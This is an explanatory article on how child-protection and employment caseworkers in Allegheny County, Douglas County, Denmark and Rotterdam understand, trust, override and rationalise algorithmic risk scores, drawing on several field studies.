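# What frontline caseworkers say about working with algorithmic decision tools

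## Which tools do caseworkers use, and where do they enter a decision?

Caseworkers are public employees who handle individual cases in child protection, employment services or benefits. They decide, for example, whether anybody visits a family after a teacher's phone call, or which job placement programme an unemployed person has to join. Many of them now work with a decision-support tool, which is software that gives a score, a ranking or an overview to the person who formally makes the decision. How much of the decision the caseworker makes in practice depends on what the software displays and on how hard the office makes it to depart from the software's output.

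Researchers have written much more about whether these tools are accurate and fair than about what the people who use them think. When Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues reported on a child maltreatment hotline in Pennsylvania in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), they knew of almost no earlier research on workers' experience of these systems, although the hotline had used its tool for about five years.

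### Why this work involves discretion

Most writing on caseworkers starts from a 1980 book by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, which grouped teachers, police officers, judges and caseworkers together as street-level bureaucrats. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) lists the three characteristics he gave them: they deal with citizens directly, they have discretion within a bureaucratic structure, and their decisions can greatly affect people's lives.

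Discretion here means a worker's freedom to choose between permitted decisions in an individual case. It exists because legislators write general rules that workers must apply to particular cases. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives examples such as deciding whether an applicant is employable, or whether parents count as unwilling to pay for their child's studies, so that the state should not deduct their share from the grant. A statute can provide the category, but someone still has to decide whether a person falls into it. Lipsky argued that such decisions, taken together, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". *Dimensions of Discretion* (Hupe, 2013) likewise holds that policies get their final form and substance at street level. Lipsky also thought that some discretion would remain despite any attempt to remove it.

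Caseworkers' discretion still has limits. Superiors countersign their decisions, legal staff may check them in advance, and citizens can object and go to court. There were good reasons for such controls. Bovens and Zouridis report that before computers arrived, the Dutch officials who awarded student grants had the discretion to give a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. They also describe a head of department who saw a student drive up to the office and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The same discretion allowed officials to ring students up, as they sometimes did, to ask how they were getting on.

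### From the street to the screen

Bovens and Zouridis use the same grants office as their main example of how computers change this kind of work. The office began to mechanise in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and officers had less room for judgement as the categories became more rigid. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision, which an officer could reject but in practice accepted by pressing a button. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person looked at the case only if the student lodged an objection. About ten years later the clerks' jobs began to disappear too, because students were entering their own data.

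Bovens and Zouridis describe bureaucracies moving through three types of organisation. In a street-level bureaucracy, the computer registers data and an official handles the whole case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the computer leads and the official plays only a partial role in each case. In a system-level bureaucracy, the only officials who deal with individual cases are those who answer questions or handle objections. Discretion then moves to the people who design the system, who have to decide, for instance, what a vague term in the law will mean in the code.

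The argument is explicitly limited to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework. On this account, the change should come most easily where the law has an if/then form. A law that only lists interests for an official to weigh is much harder to turn into a decision tree. A good deal of casework requires this kind of weighing. For example, no if/then rule settles whether a truant child and a parent who may be using drugs together justify a home visit.

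The predicted full shift from street to system is therefore doubtful for caseworkers, though the middle stage describes many of them fairly well. *Digital Discretion*, a review of research on information technology and street-level work, concludes that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is decreasing, but that the workers' degree of professionalisation affects how far the change goes. In *The Digital Welfare State*, a doctoral thesis on Rotterdam, Kersing reports that much of the work in Dutch welfare offices has moved to the screen, but face-to-face meetings continue. An online form has replaced a first meeting, and later conversations are often about gaps and mistakes in the data.

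### Four kinds of tool

What is on the screen differs a lot from office to office, and the differences matter for what workers say about it.

**Scores from linked records.** A risk score is a number that a statistical model computes from records to rank cases by how likely a specified future event is. Among the most publicised examples is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used since August 2016 in the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh. Its developers started from nearly 77,000 past referrals (reports of concern about a child) and 800 pieces of administrative data, according to an April 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. For the second version, they used jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records but dropped the public benefit records used in the first, according to the department's methodology report, *Allegheny Family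 Screening Tool* (2019). The tool produces a score from 1 to 20, which the people who take referral calls and their supervisors see.

According to the 2024 review, the score estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. The county's public web page describes it more loosely, as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. These outcomes differ because a child can be harmed without a court finding out, and removal depends on decisions by caseworkers and judges. The first version of the model also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that prediction because it meant a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

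**Forms that the worker fills in** are older and far more common in American child protection than scores computed from linked records. The worker answers a short list of questions about the family, and a formula turns the answers into a level of risk. According to the Allegheny department, some version of one family of these forms, Structured Decision Making, was in use in about two thirds of American states in 2024. The department objects that the forms have to be short, that they contain subjective items and that workers make mistakes in filling them in. It was defending its own alternative, so its objections call for some caution, but the contrast it draws matters to the worker. A worker who fills in a form supplies every input and sees the result that follows, while a score from linked records is based on hundreds of data fields that people in other agencies entered for other purposes.

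**Profiling tools for the unemployed.** A profiling tool predicts which newly unemployed people will stay unemployed for long. Denmark's National Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment built and introduced one, and Flügge and colleagues mention that Austria and Portugal were adopting similar tools. Each prediction is meant to support a caseworker's decision about what help or obligations a person gets. Unemployed people also encounter the tool, and in the Danish study neither they nor the caseworkers were clear about its value. The prediction enters at a less hurried point in the work than a child protection score does. It comes near the start of a relationship that may last months, with the person it concerns in the room.

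A **dashboard** is a screen that summarises and filters a caseload from registered data, and it doesn't have to predict anything. Kersing studied one in Rotterdam's Work and Income Department, where the users included frontline staff who deal with people on benefits. Workers use a dashboard early, when they are choosing which clients on a long list to look at, and it gives them no recommendation to accept or reject. It can still do harm, because a client whom the filter leaves out may get no decision at all.

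### What was still running in late 2026

Allegheny County appeared to be still using its tool at the end of October 2026, when the department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described it in the present tense. The department's 2024 review also named Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas) as users of decision aids. Illinois, however, had dropped its predictive tool by April 2022, according to the Associated Press report *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022). Federal funding now supports expansion. The Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), dated 28 May, invites state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies to compete for grants.

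The evidence on the European tools is less current. Flügge and colleagues described the Danish profiling tool as in place in April 2021, but job centres may have stopped using it since. Kersing defended the Rotterdam thesis in March 2026, but the fieldwork was done earlier, so it doesn't show whether the dashboard was still in use in autumn 2026.

### One referral in Allegheny County

Suppose a teacher calls the Allegheny hotline because a nine-year-old, an only child, keeps missing school and the teacher thinks the child's mother is using drugs.

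The first sorting happens before any score matters. State staff classify each referral by what the caller alleges. If the allegation meets the legal definition of abuse, the county must investigate, and it does so every time. The remaining referrals, the large majority, mostly concern neglect. The department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) gives truancy and parental substance use as examples, so the teacher's call belongs here. With these the county has a choice. It can screen the referral in, which means sending it for investigation, or screen it out, which means closing it without one. The software computes a score for both classes of referral, but staff use it only for the second, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan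 were also on the team that built the tool.)

The call then goes to a screener, the caseworker who takes reports and recommends whether to investigate. The screener questions the teacher, checks the details against official records, adds anyone else who lives in the household, and looks everyone up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links child protection history to records from other public services. The screener runs the tool only after completing these steps. Before 2016, the steps ended with the record search. The county expected screeners to consult the same warehouse, but they had little guidance on how to use what they found, and according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the county could not confirm that they had looked.

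What comes up on the screen depends on the score and on the ages of the children. For this household, under the rules that the county described in 2024, there are three possibilities:

| Score | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | "Low-risk protocol" | Screen out |
| 13 to 17 | The number | None |
| 18 to 20 | "High-risk protocol" in place of the number | Screen in |

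If the child in the first row had a four-year-old brother, the score of 5 would come with no default, because the low-risk protocol applies only when every child is at least seven. The high-risk protocol requires only one child under sixteen. The defaults are therefore at the two ends of the scale, where workers also seem to focus. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) found that workers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle.

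The screener then writes a recommendation, which may go with the score or against it. A supervisor receives the recommendation, the case report and the score, and makes the final decision. The supervisor can agree with the screener, disagree, or send the report back and ask for another call to the teacher. The office makes more than 80 of these final decisions a day.

At the highest scores, a supervisor can screen a case in without any special step, but screening it out requires an override, a decision that departs from what the tool recommends or requires by default. In 2022, Kawakami and colleagues called a score of 18 or more a "mandatory" screen-in, while the county's 2024 review uses the term "default" and notes that supervisors regularly override the defaults. The two descriptions are compatible, since even the "mandatory" version had an override process, but the choice of word may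 well affect how free people feel. Only the supervisor can override, so a screener who thinks the high-risk label is wrong for a family can say so in the recommendation and hope to persuade the supervisor.

The county uses the score only when deciding whether to investigate. If it screens the referral in, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to reach a conclusion. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so it plays no direct part in the decision to open a case or to ask a court to remove the child.

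### Blame and limited control

When software advises and a person signs off, it raises the question of who answers for a bad outcome. The term researchers most often borrow for this problem is the "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced it to describe how people mistakenly hold "a human actor who had limited control" responsible when an automated system did much of the acting. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the human takes the blame and the technology appears sound.

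One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the operators misread what they could see and shut off the emergency pumps. Journalists blamed "human error" in their headlines. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had put up with faulty filters for weeks, and designers had built a control room that hid the state of the plant.

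A moral crumple zone requires both that a person gets the blame and that they had only limited control. Elish treats this as more than ordinary scapegoating because the blame also protects the technology's reputation. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. Its operators had limited control, since they had almost no means of knowing that anything was wrong. But the case doesn't qualify because the operators weren't blamed. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on the causes and had put the fault on the manufacturer.

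Applying Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone to casework takes some care, because Elish wrote about reactors, aircraft and cars, where the automated system itself acts. The Allegheny tool does not send anyone to a family's door. If screeners have limited control, the limits must come from something else, such as a default they cannot override or a score they cannot break down. A screener is in a moral crumple zone only if she is also blamed for the decision she had limited control over. The term does not cover a screener who is blamed, however harshly, for a decision that was fully hers to make, or one whom the software constrained but nobody holds responsible.

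## How do American screeners make sense of a risk score?

A screener in Allegheny County might see a risk score of 16 with no reasons given. She has to judge from the caller's story, the family's records and her memory of other scores whether the 16 is grounds for sending somebody to the house. Three studies have examined how American child protection workers do this. In all three, workers had a limited grasp of the model and checked its output against their own reading of the referral. This checking probably catches some of the model's mistakes and also protects the worker's first opinion, but it is unclear which effect is larger.

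### Who the researchers watched

Kawakami and colleagues visited the Allegheny hotline twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They sat beside screeners taking calls and asked them to think aloud as they wrote their recommendations. They saw 32 calls, but only seven led to a recommendation that used the tool. They also saw two of the supervisors make 14 decisions with it. Much of what the study reports about the score therefore comes from interviews, in which workers described past cases from memory.

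The second study, which Wildeman wrote with Martin Eiermann, Maria Fitzpatrick and Katharine Sadowski, has the opposite strength because it uses transcripts of real meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, a wealthy suburb of Denver. A supervisor and at least two caseworkers meet there in the morning to go through the previous day's referrals and agree on a recommendation for each one. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), who built the county's tool, a close relative of Allegheny's, describe this process in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*. The county introduced the tool in February 2019 as part of a randomised trial in which some teams saw the scores and others did not. It videotaped 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings survived, covering 207 referrals. Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral on average, with a range from one minute to 40.

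These transcripts are a rare record of what workers said to each other while deciding. But the workers knew they were on camera, the tool was new to them, and only some of the 207 referrals went to teams that could see a score.

Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders in two county agencies, read 21 practice documents and observed staff using the tools on seven occasions. They then took their first findings to 11 focus groups with 39 people, including some who had developed or evaluated the tools. Their conference abstract doesn't name the counties, but it describes supervisors opening the score in a team meeting during a research study. That sounds a lot like Douglas County, so the three studies may be less independent than they look.

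Allegheny County's staff had used their tool for about five years, and it came with default decisions for extreme scores. Douglas County's staff had just started using theirs and were not required to act on any score. Where workers in both counties reacted the same way, neither the newness of the tool nor the defaults can fully explain the reaction.

### Learning the model from its scores

Allegheny's workers remembered a training session some years earlier on how to run the tool and open the score. Few could recall anyone explaining which records the model used or how much each counted, and one screener asked the interviewer about this. The county had deliberately limited the explanation. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the tool's designers and administrators worried that workers who understood the model would change what they entered to get the score they wanted.

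Screeners in Allegheny County were guessing at what went into the risk score, although the county had published most of that information. In its 2019 methodology report, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists the predictors in the second version of the model, from the mother's age at the child's birth to the months a parent has spent in the county jail, and offers the weights on request.

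In an earlier survey, most screeners said they understood the tool. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), 94 percent of the screeners who answered in February 2017 said they understood what the score predicted, and 89 percent said they understood the data behind it. Several things might explain why Kawakami and colleagues later found less understanding. The county replaced the model in November 2018, and five of the nine screeners in the later study had joined after the tool arrived. People who say on a form that they understand something may also not be able to explain it to a researcher, so the interviews came closer than the survey to measuring what screeners knew.

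With so little information, the screeners made a game of guessing the score. One would research a family, notice a long history, guess a number and then run the tool to see how close she was. Another said colleagues would "gamble on what this score's gonna be." Kawakami and colleagues report that the guesses were often accurate.

Guessing is a decent way for screeners to learn what scores to expect, but a poor way to learn the reasons for them. If a screener guesses 18 because the family has a long history, and the score is 18, she still doesn't know whether the history explains it. Families with many past referrals tend to differ from other families in several ways, and any of these differences could have produced the score. Some workers saw this problem themselves. One said screeners were always assuming that one particular factor had to be driving the score.

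A second method was closer to an experiment. To find out how a father's records affected a score, a worker would leave him out, run the tool, then add him and run it again. Since only the father changed, the difference between the two scores showed the combined effect of his records, but not whether his age, his jail record or his earlier referrals mattered. The tool also uses saved records, so workers couldn't change much without making the official case record inaccurate. One screener wanted a version that let her remove items one by one and see how the score changed.

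This method also depends on the score staying the same when nothing else changes. But a supervisor who ran the tool several times on what seemed to be the same information saw the score go from 14 to 7. Such experiences led several workers to distrust the tool. The county may have had an ordinary explanation, such as a record that somebody was still completing, but the supervisor didn't know it. Workers could report odd scores in a field in the software, but they said they rarely got a useful answer.

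When a score looked strange, Allegheny's screeners asked each other about it. The procedure assigns one screener and one supervisor to a referral, but the screeners work in an open room, close enough to overhear everything. One supervisor gave the example of a score of 19 on a referral where nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it. These conversations can correct one person's mistake, but they can also spread it to the whole room.

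Douglas County did more to prepare its staff, requiring a three-hour training session, but the results were similar. One caseworker said a high score meant "there's a lot of risk factors." Others admitted they hadn't read the training materials or didn't know which records the model used. This is perhaps unsurprising, since according to Vaithianathan and colleagues, trainers spent much of the session on policy and practice and gave only a brief overview of the model. The Douglas teams also played the game of guessing the score. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8, heard a colleague say 15, asked whether the family had much history, and stuck with 8. When a referral arrived too late in the day for the tool to score it, the team sometimes guessed anyway.

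### Which of their beliefs were right?

Kawakami and colleagues compared what Allegheny's workers believed about the model with what it actually used. The workers understood the broad patterns fairly well but the details less well.

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Many past referrals raise the score | Right |
| More people on the referral raise the score | Right for parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims; wrong for other children, whose number lowers it |
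| Younger children score higher | Largely right, though a teenager with a long history can also score high |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | Wrong from November 2018, when the county took benefit records out |
| The current allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong from 2018, when the county added broad categories of allegation |

The mistake about household size is understandable, because the screen shows only the highest score of any child on the referral. If a screener adds a second child who scores higher than the first, the number on the screen can go up, even though the model gives a negative weight to the number of other children. A screener who learned how the model works by watching that number could conclude that more children meant more risk.

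The belief about benefits is more serious because it came with a moral objection. One supervisor reasoned that using public assistance left records that raised a family's score, even though they didn't show that a child was in danger. By then, the model had not used benefit records for some time. Even in the version that did, they could raise or lower a score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that for 45 percent of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without them. The supervisor was partly right about poverty, though, because the second version's predictors include a poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth.

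The first version of the model left out the caller's allegations. Screeners asked the county to include them, and the county agreed because it thought this would give screeners more confidence in the score. A few years later, some of the people using the tool didn't know about the change. One screener told the researchers that allegations made no difference, then reran an existing case after adding new allegations of neglect and a caregiver's substance abuse, and saw the score rise.

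These mistakes matter because workers used their beliefs to decide how much weight to give a score. A supervisor who thinks benefit payments have inflated a score of 19 will mentally lower it, even when the model doesn't use benefit payments and there is no such inflation to correct.

### What the worker has that the model lacks

Workers had better grounds for discounting a score when they knew something about the family that was not in the records. The Allegheny model uses only administrative data and a short list of allegation types. The screener has just spent up to an hour on the referral, including time on the phone with the caller, and can consider the caller's motives, tone of voice and relationship to the child.

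Custody disputes were the example that came up most. Separated parents report each other repeatedly, and each call adds to the child's count of past referrals. One screener said that these "retaliation reports" pile up until the score indicates that the family should be investigated, whatever the latest call is about. The county had noticed the same problem. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that it dropped its prediction of future referrals partly because high scores could reflect children caught up in custody disputes. But the model still used the number of past referrals as a predictor, so the workers' complaint still partly applied.

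One screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a score that seemed high mainly because a child's father was wrongly included on the referral. He was in jail and never saw the child. Jail records are among the model's predictors, but the screener saw the father's being in jail as a reason he could not hurt the child. With no other sign of immediate danger, the workers overrode the score. In another case, a screener set aside a parent's criminal record because it was more than ten years old and the parent had since started a new life.

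Context could also raise workers' concern about a referral with a low score. Workers in Allegheny screened in one such referral because the caller had described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit.

The Douglas teams reasoned similarly. They trusted reports from doctors and police officers more than reports from adults who were divorcing. They knew which families already had a social worker or a place in a substance abuse programme. They did not investigate a parent just for drinking regularly, but they did if a child said the parent had driven her while drunk. Farley and colleagues also found that staff complained that the tool's output poorly matched the content of the referral.

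All this is real information, and a model that lacks it will sometimes be wrong in ways that a competent worker can spot. But a worker who uses it may still be wrong. For example, a parent in a custody battle may report the other parent out of spite and still be telling the truth. The Allegheny and Douglas studies describe how workers reasoned, but neither reports what later happened to the children in these examples, so we can't tell how good that reasoning was.

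### What a 20 meant in Douglas County

The risk score in Douglas County, as in Allegheny, is a rank. Vaithianathan and colleagues took past referrals from the Denver area, ordered them by the model's estimate of how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years, and cut the list into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 places a child in the top 5 percent, while a 12 places the child above roughly 55 percent of the referrals in that list.

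The score ranks children by risk and doesn't give the probability of removal. At the time of filming, a child with a score of 20 had about a 35 percent chance of removal within two years, and a child with a score below 9 had a chance of under 5 percent. The first child was more than seven times as likely to be removed as the second. But even at a score of 20, removal was less likely than not, so a worker who reads "20 out of 20" as near certainty has badly misread it.

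The tool displayed these percentages in a chart next to the score, but Wildeman and his co-authors found that the caseworkers talked only about the score. No team in the transcripts agreed on a threshold for giving a child a second look, such as a more than 15 percent chance of removal, and then used the chart to see which scores qualified.

One result is that the score is hard to learn from. A team that dismisses a 20 will usually see no removal follow, because about two thirds of such children are not removed in that period. (Screening out the referral may make removal even less likely, since nobody from the agency visits.) A useful warning can therefore look to the team like a false alarm most of the time. A 20 was also a considerably stronger warning in Pittsburgh than in the Denver suburbs. In the data on which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services tested its second version,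 around 55 percent of referrals with a 20 ended in placement outside the home within two years.

### Ignored, accepted or explained away

What workers did with a score depended on where it fell on the scale and on whether they already agreed with it.

Screeners mostly ignored scores in the middle. A Douglas caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and said she didn't know what it meant. Another described middling scores as useless. In Allegheny, where the display runs from green to red, a screener said supervisors swore about the "yellow reports." Screeners have to make a yes-or-no decision, and a middling score doesn't seem to favour either answer the way a very high or very low one does. Allegheny's rules didn't help much either, as the office expected in 2019 that 72 percent of referrals would fall outside both its high-risk and low-risk protocols.

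An ambiguous score doesn't help workers decide an uncertain case, which is frustrating because many wanted help with those cases. All four Allegheny supervisors and four of the nine screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they used the score when they were unsure. One screener found it useful for reports of a dirty house, where she worried that she might be passing moral judgement on a family whose culture differed from hers. A supervisor said that a high score could turn "something iffy" into a clear decision to investigate.

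Mid-range scores were sometimes more informative than workers realized. One Douglas team couldn't decide whether the evidence justified an investigation, so it looked up the score, which was 8. A caseworker remarked that this roughly matched how the team was feeling, and the team got nothing from it. But on the county's own chart, an 8 meant a less than 5 percent chance of removal, so the team had mistaken a fairly clear prediction of low risk for an uncertain one.

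When a score confirmed what the team already thought, workers said that it made sense, or sounded about right, and went on to the next referral. Wildeman and his co-authors found no case in which a caseworker criticised a score that agreed with her. Yet everything the workers disliked about the model, such as the weight it gave to old history, applied to those scores as well.

Teams criticized the model when its score differed from their own judgment, and Wildeman and his co-authors sort the criticism into three complaints. The first was that the model gave too much weight to the past. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19, reasoning that the family's earlier troubles were over and the agency had already looked into them. The second was that particular factors, such as alcohol, moved the score too much. The third was that the model lacked context. One team thought a score reflected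 old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was staying temporarily with a new step-parent. These discussions seldom changed the decision.

Some of the explanations were wrong. Caseworkers in Douglas County attributed several scores to a parent's criminal record, but their model used no data on parents' criminal histories. The workers could see those records on their screens and assumed the model used them too. In another case, they attributed a high score to a parent's drinking. The model did not use the current allegations, so drinking could have raised the score only if older records reflected it.

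Wildeman and his co-authors call this rationalising. Kawakami and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Allegheny and call it calibration, meaning that workers adjust how far they rely on the score according to what they know. I don't think either word covers all the cases. A screener who knows that the father is in jail has a fact that bears on the child's safety, and she would know it whatever the score was. A caseworker who sees an unwelcome score and says that it's "probably because of the alcohol" is guessing, and she looked for an explanation only after she disagreed. The lack of comment on scores that confirmed workers' judgments suggests that a good part of the Douglas criticism was this kind of guessing.

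In the Douglas workers' defence, their trainers had told them that the score did not reflect the current allegations or show whether a report met the threshold for opening a case. A caseworker who set aside a low score because a child had a fresh injury was following her training.

The timing of the score also mattered, because teams saw it only after they had reached a provisional decision and had an opinion to defend. Vaithianathan and colleagues had considered this, and in a four-week trial the county first showed teams the score at the start of the discussion and then moved it to the end. Showing it early might have saved time and reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But a team that saw a high score first might have screened the referral in without further thought. The county chose to show the score at the end, which kept it from influencing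 the discussion but very likely made it easier to dismiss.

### Removal in two years, safety today

Some disagreements were about what the model should predict rather than about missing facts. A worker could accept that the model was accurate and still think it predicted the wrong thing.

Screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County told Kawakami and colleagues that they base their decisions on evidence of immediate danger, such as whether there is food in the house or whether the person who hit the child still lives there. The score estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years, and one worker said that this sometimes did not feel very relevant to her decision. A supervisor worried that screeners would take the word "risk" to mean immediate danger. The county's Department of Human Services may encourage that mistake by referring to harm on its web page.

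In Douglas, the team screened out a neglect referral with a score of 19. One caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with, even if only in small pieces, and had eventually got home from school. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the child was not in danger that day, but weak grounds for thinking the family was not heading for serious trouble. Having only small pieces of soap might even suggest that it was.

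The designers chose the longer horizon deliberately. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the model is best at assessing longer-term risk, while a screener can assess the current allegation on her own, so the two together should give a fuller picture than either alone. For this reason, the designers left allegations out of the first version. The county also hoped to shift the whole field from an almost exclusive focus on the allegation towards what it called latent risk. In Douglas County, the designers tried predicting removal and repeat referral over both 12 and 24 months before settling on removal within 24. Vaithianathan and colleagues add that a model that predicts over a long period is less likely to lose accuracy as policies and records change.

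This division of labour is sensible on paper, but the worker has to know how to combine the two halves. Suppose the allegation is mild and the score is 17. Should she investigate a family that has done nothing very wrong today because it resembles families that later broke down? Some of Allegheny's workers were open to the idea but couldn't tell how to do it. Others rejected it outright because they didn't think a forecast was a proper reason for a child protection visit. The staff Farley and colleagues interviewed also said that the tool fitted poorly with statutory requirements. This seems fair, since a screening decision has to rest on whether a report meets the legal criteria.

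An Allegheny supervisor said a wrong score was easy to spot when the only complaint was that a 15- or 16-year-old was skipping school, because truancy did not put a child of that age at high risk. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepted that many of its highest-scoring children were older and that the allegations about them did not feel like abuse or neglect to staff, but it pointed to hospital records. In the first version of the model, 0.65 percent of children with the top placement score had gone to hospital for a self-inflicted injury or suicide attempt, compared with 0.03 percent of those with the lowest. The rate for the top-scoring children was about 21 times as high, although more than 99 percent of them had no such visit.

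Both sides could be right about these teenagers, since the risk may be real and investigating the parents may still be the wrong response. The county more or less conceded this in 2019, when it said it should look for ways to divert them from child protection to other kinds of support. Until it did, screeners had two options for a 16-year-old with a high score, neither designed for teenagers.

One Allegheny screener raised a deeper objection, that the risk of removal within two years was bound to go up if the agency got involved, because nobody else can remove a child. On this view, the model partly predicts what the agency will do. The county answers that the outcome is reasonably independent of the agency because a judge decides on removal, with lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. That is true of the final step, but a case usually reaches the judge because somebody screened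 in a referral and an investigator found something. The screener was being asked to use the forecast in deciding whether to start that process.

Even a screener who accepts the designers' reasoning has trouble acting on it, because the investigator who makes the visit doesn't learn the reason for it. In Douglas County, the designers foresaw that an investigator might not understand why a team had sent her out on a mild allegation, and that if she looked only into the allegation, the chance to offer the family help would be lost. The county, like Allegheny, still withheld the score from investigators so that it would not interfere with their clinical judgement.

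## What do Danish social workers say about scoring referrals about children?

Danish social workers have much less experience with these tools than the screeners in Allegheny County. Ratner and Schrøder, in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, count four Danish attempts to build a child protection model between 2017 and 2022, none of which became part of ordinary casework. The social workers who tried one were open to some help. But in Copenhagen the tool answered a question they found easy, and in the towns of Silkeborg and Hjørring it gave a single score for what they saw as two separate questions.

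A municipality must assess within 24 hours how serious a referral is, and the yearly number of referrals rose from about 97,000 in 2015 to about 138,000 in 2019. Some referrals contain only a few concrete details while others contain a lot of information, and what the municipality already knows about the family is stored in several computer systems, according to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* (2023), which describes the research project behind the Silkeborg and Hjørring tool.

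### Who spoke for the staff

Most of the research on these projects rests on interviews with the people who commissioned or built the tools. Ratner and Schrøder conducted 39 interviews with project leaders, data scientists, municipal directors and others in similar positions. Jørgensen and Nissen followed the Copenhagen project in 2019 and 2020 for *Making sense of decision support systems in child protection* (2022). They interviewed the top manager, three digital managers and the data scientists, but no frontline staff. A digital consultant arranged and attended every interview. He had trained as a social worker, so readers may mistake his quotations for the views of practising social workers, although his job was to help develop the tool.

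These researchers learned what frontline staff thought mainly from evaluation reports that the municipalities wrote for themselves, which sum up a whole team's views in a sentence or two. Still, the reports are easier to believe because they were unflattering even though the municipalities had spent money on the tools.

Silkeborg and Hjørring are the exception, because a researcher from the team that built the tool watched the social workers there try it and interviewed them afterwards. Clara Siboni Lund's study of their views appeared in *Uden for nummer* (2019), a research journal for members of the Danish Association of Social Workers. *Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024) summarises the study as part of an audit of the tool, but does not give the number of people interviewed.

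| Project | What staff saw | When they saw it | Real referrals? | Source of the staff's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | A label for urgency | While sorting new referrals | Yes, in one centre for three months in 2021 | The municipality's evaluation |
| Silkeborg and Hjørring | A score from 1 to 10, coloured green to red | After finishing the ordinary casework | Yes, 208 cases, with no effect on decisions according to the project | Observation and interviews |
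| "Municipality X" | A label for urgency | At weekly meetings, after they had set priorities | Yes, in the background | The municipality's evaluation |
| "Municipality Y" | Marks on emails that seemed urgent | In the inbox | Yes, by a test team for three months | The municipality's evaluation |

Ratner and Schrøder anonymised the last two projects. Since they set out to cover every Danish attempt, one of the two may well be Copenhagen's. If so, the table describes three projects, not four. The remaining attempt, in Gladsaxe near Copenhagen, never reached social workers.

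### Sorting the urgent from the rest

The Copenhagen tool was supposed to help social workers decide whether a referral needed an urgent response. It processed the text of the referral but used no administrative data, such as the child's age, earlier incidents or the family's income. The developers trained it on about 15,000 old referrals and social workers' decisions about which were urgent. If the person making a referral ticked a box to report suspected violence, the tool labelled the referral urgent without processing the text.

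The data scientists started with red, yellow and green labels, but they had trouble telling yellow from green and cared most about not missing a red. After a test in which the tool missed 9 urgent referrals out of 444 cases, they merged yellow into red. The consultant told Jørgensen and Nissen that a false alarm was not really an error, because the social worker would read the referral and perhaps deal with it sooner. He accepted that this took time from another urgent case. The social workers would have to find that time, and they were involved in the project only as end users.

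When staff at one local centre tried the tool on incoming referrals, the evaluation found that it made no significant difference. They already sorted referrals within an hour at most, and the assistants, screening staff and managers did not find this hard. The report concluded that there was "no demand for the solution provided by the algorithm." It added that the municipality had picked this centre because its procedures already worked well, and that a centre in difficulty might have found the tool more useful. That is reasonable, but the report had no evidence from such a centre.

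This finding seems to clash with a 2017 report that led to the Silkeborg and Hjørring tool, described in *Algorithmic constructions of risk* (Ratner and Elmholdt, 2023). Most caseworkers in the report said their assessments involved doubt and agreed that "more and better-described categories" could help. But besides having doubts about urgency, they differed over how much information to gather beyond the referral. A report that a father hit his daughter last night is plainly urgent. It is much harder to decide whether a vague worry about a withdrawn child justifies an afternoon of reading old files, and a red or green label doesn't help with that decision.

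The staff in the two anonymous municipalities were no more enthusiastic. In municipality X, the evaluation found that the tool's accuracy was rather low and that caseworkers did not trust it. Managers had feared that the labels would influence staff without their noticing, so they showed staff the labels only after the referrals had been prioritised. This kept the labels from affecting the decisions, but it also meant that nobody found out whether they would have helped staff decide.

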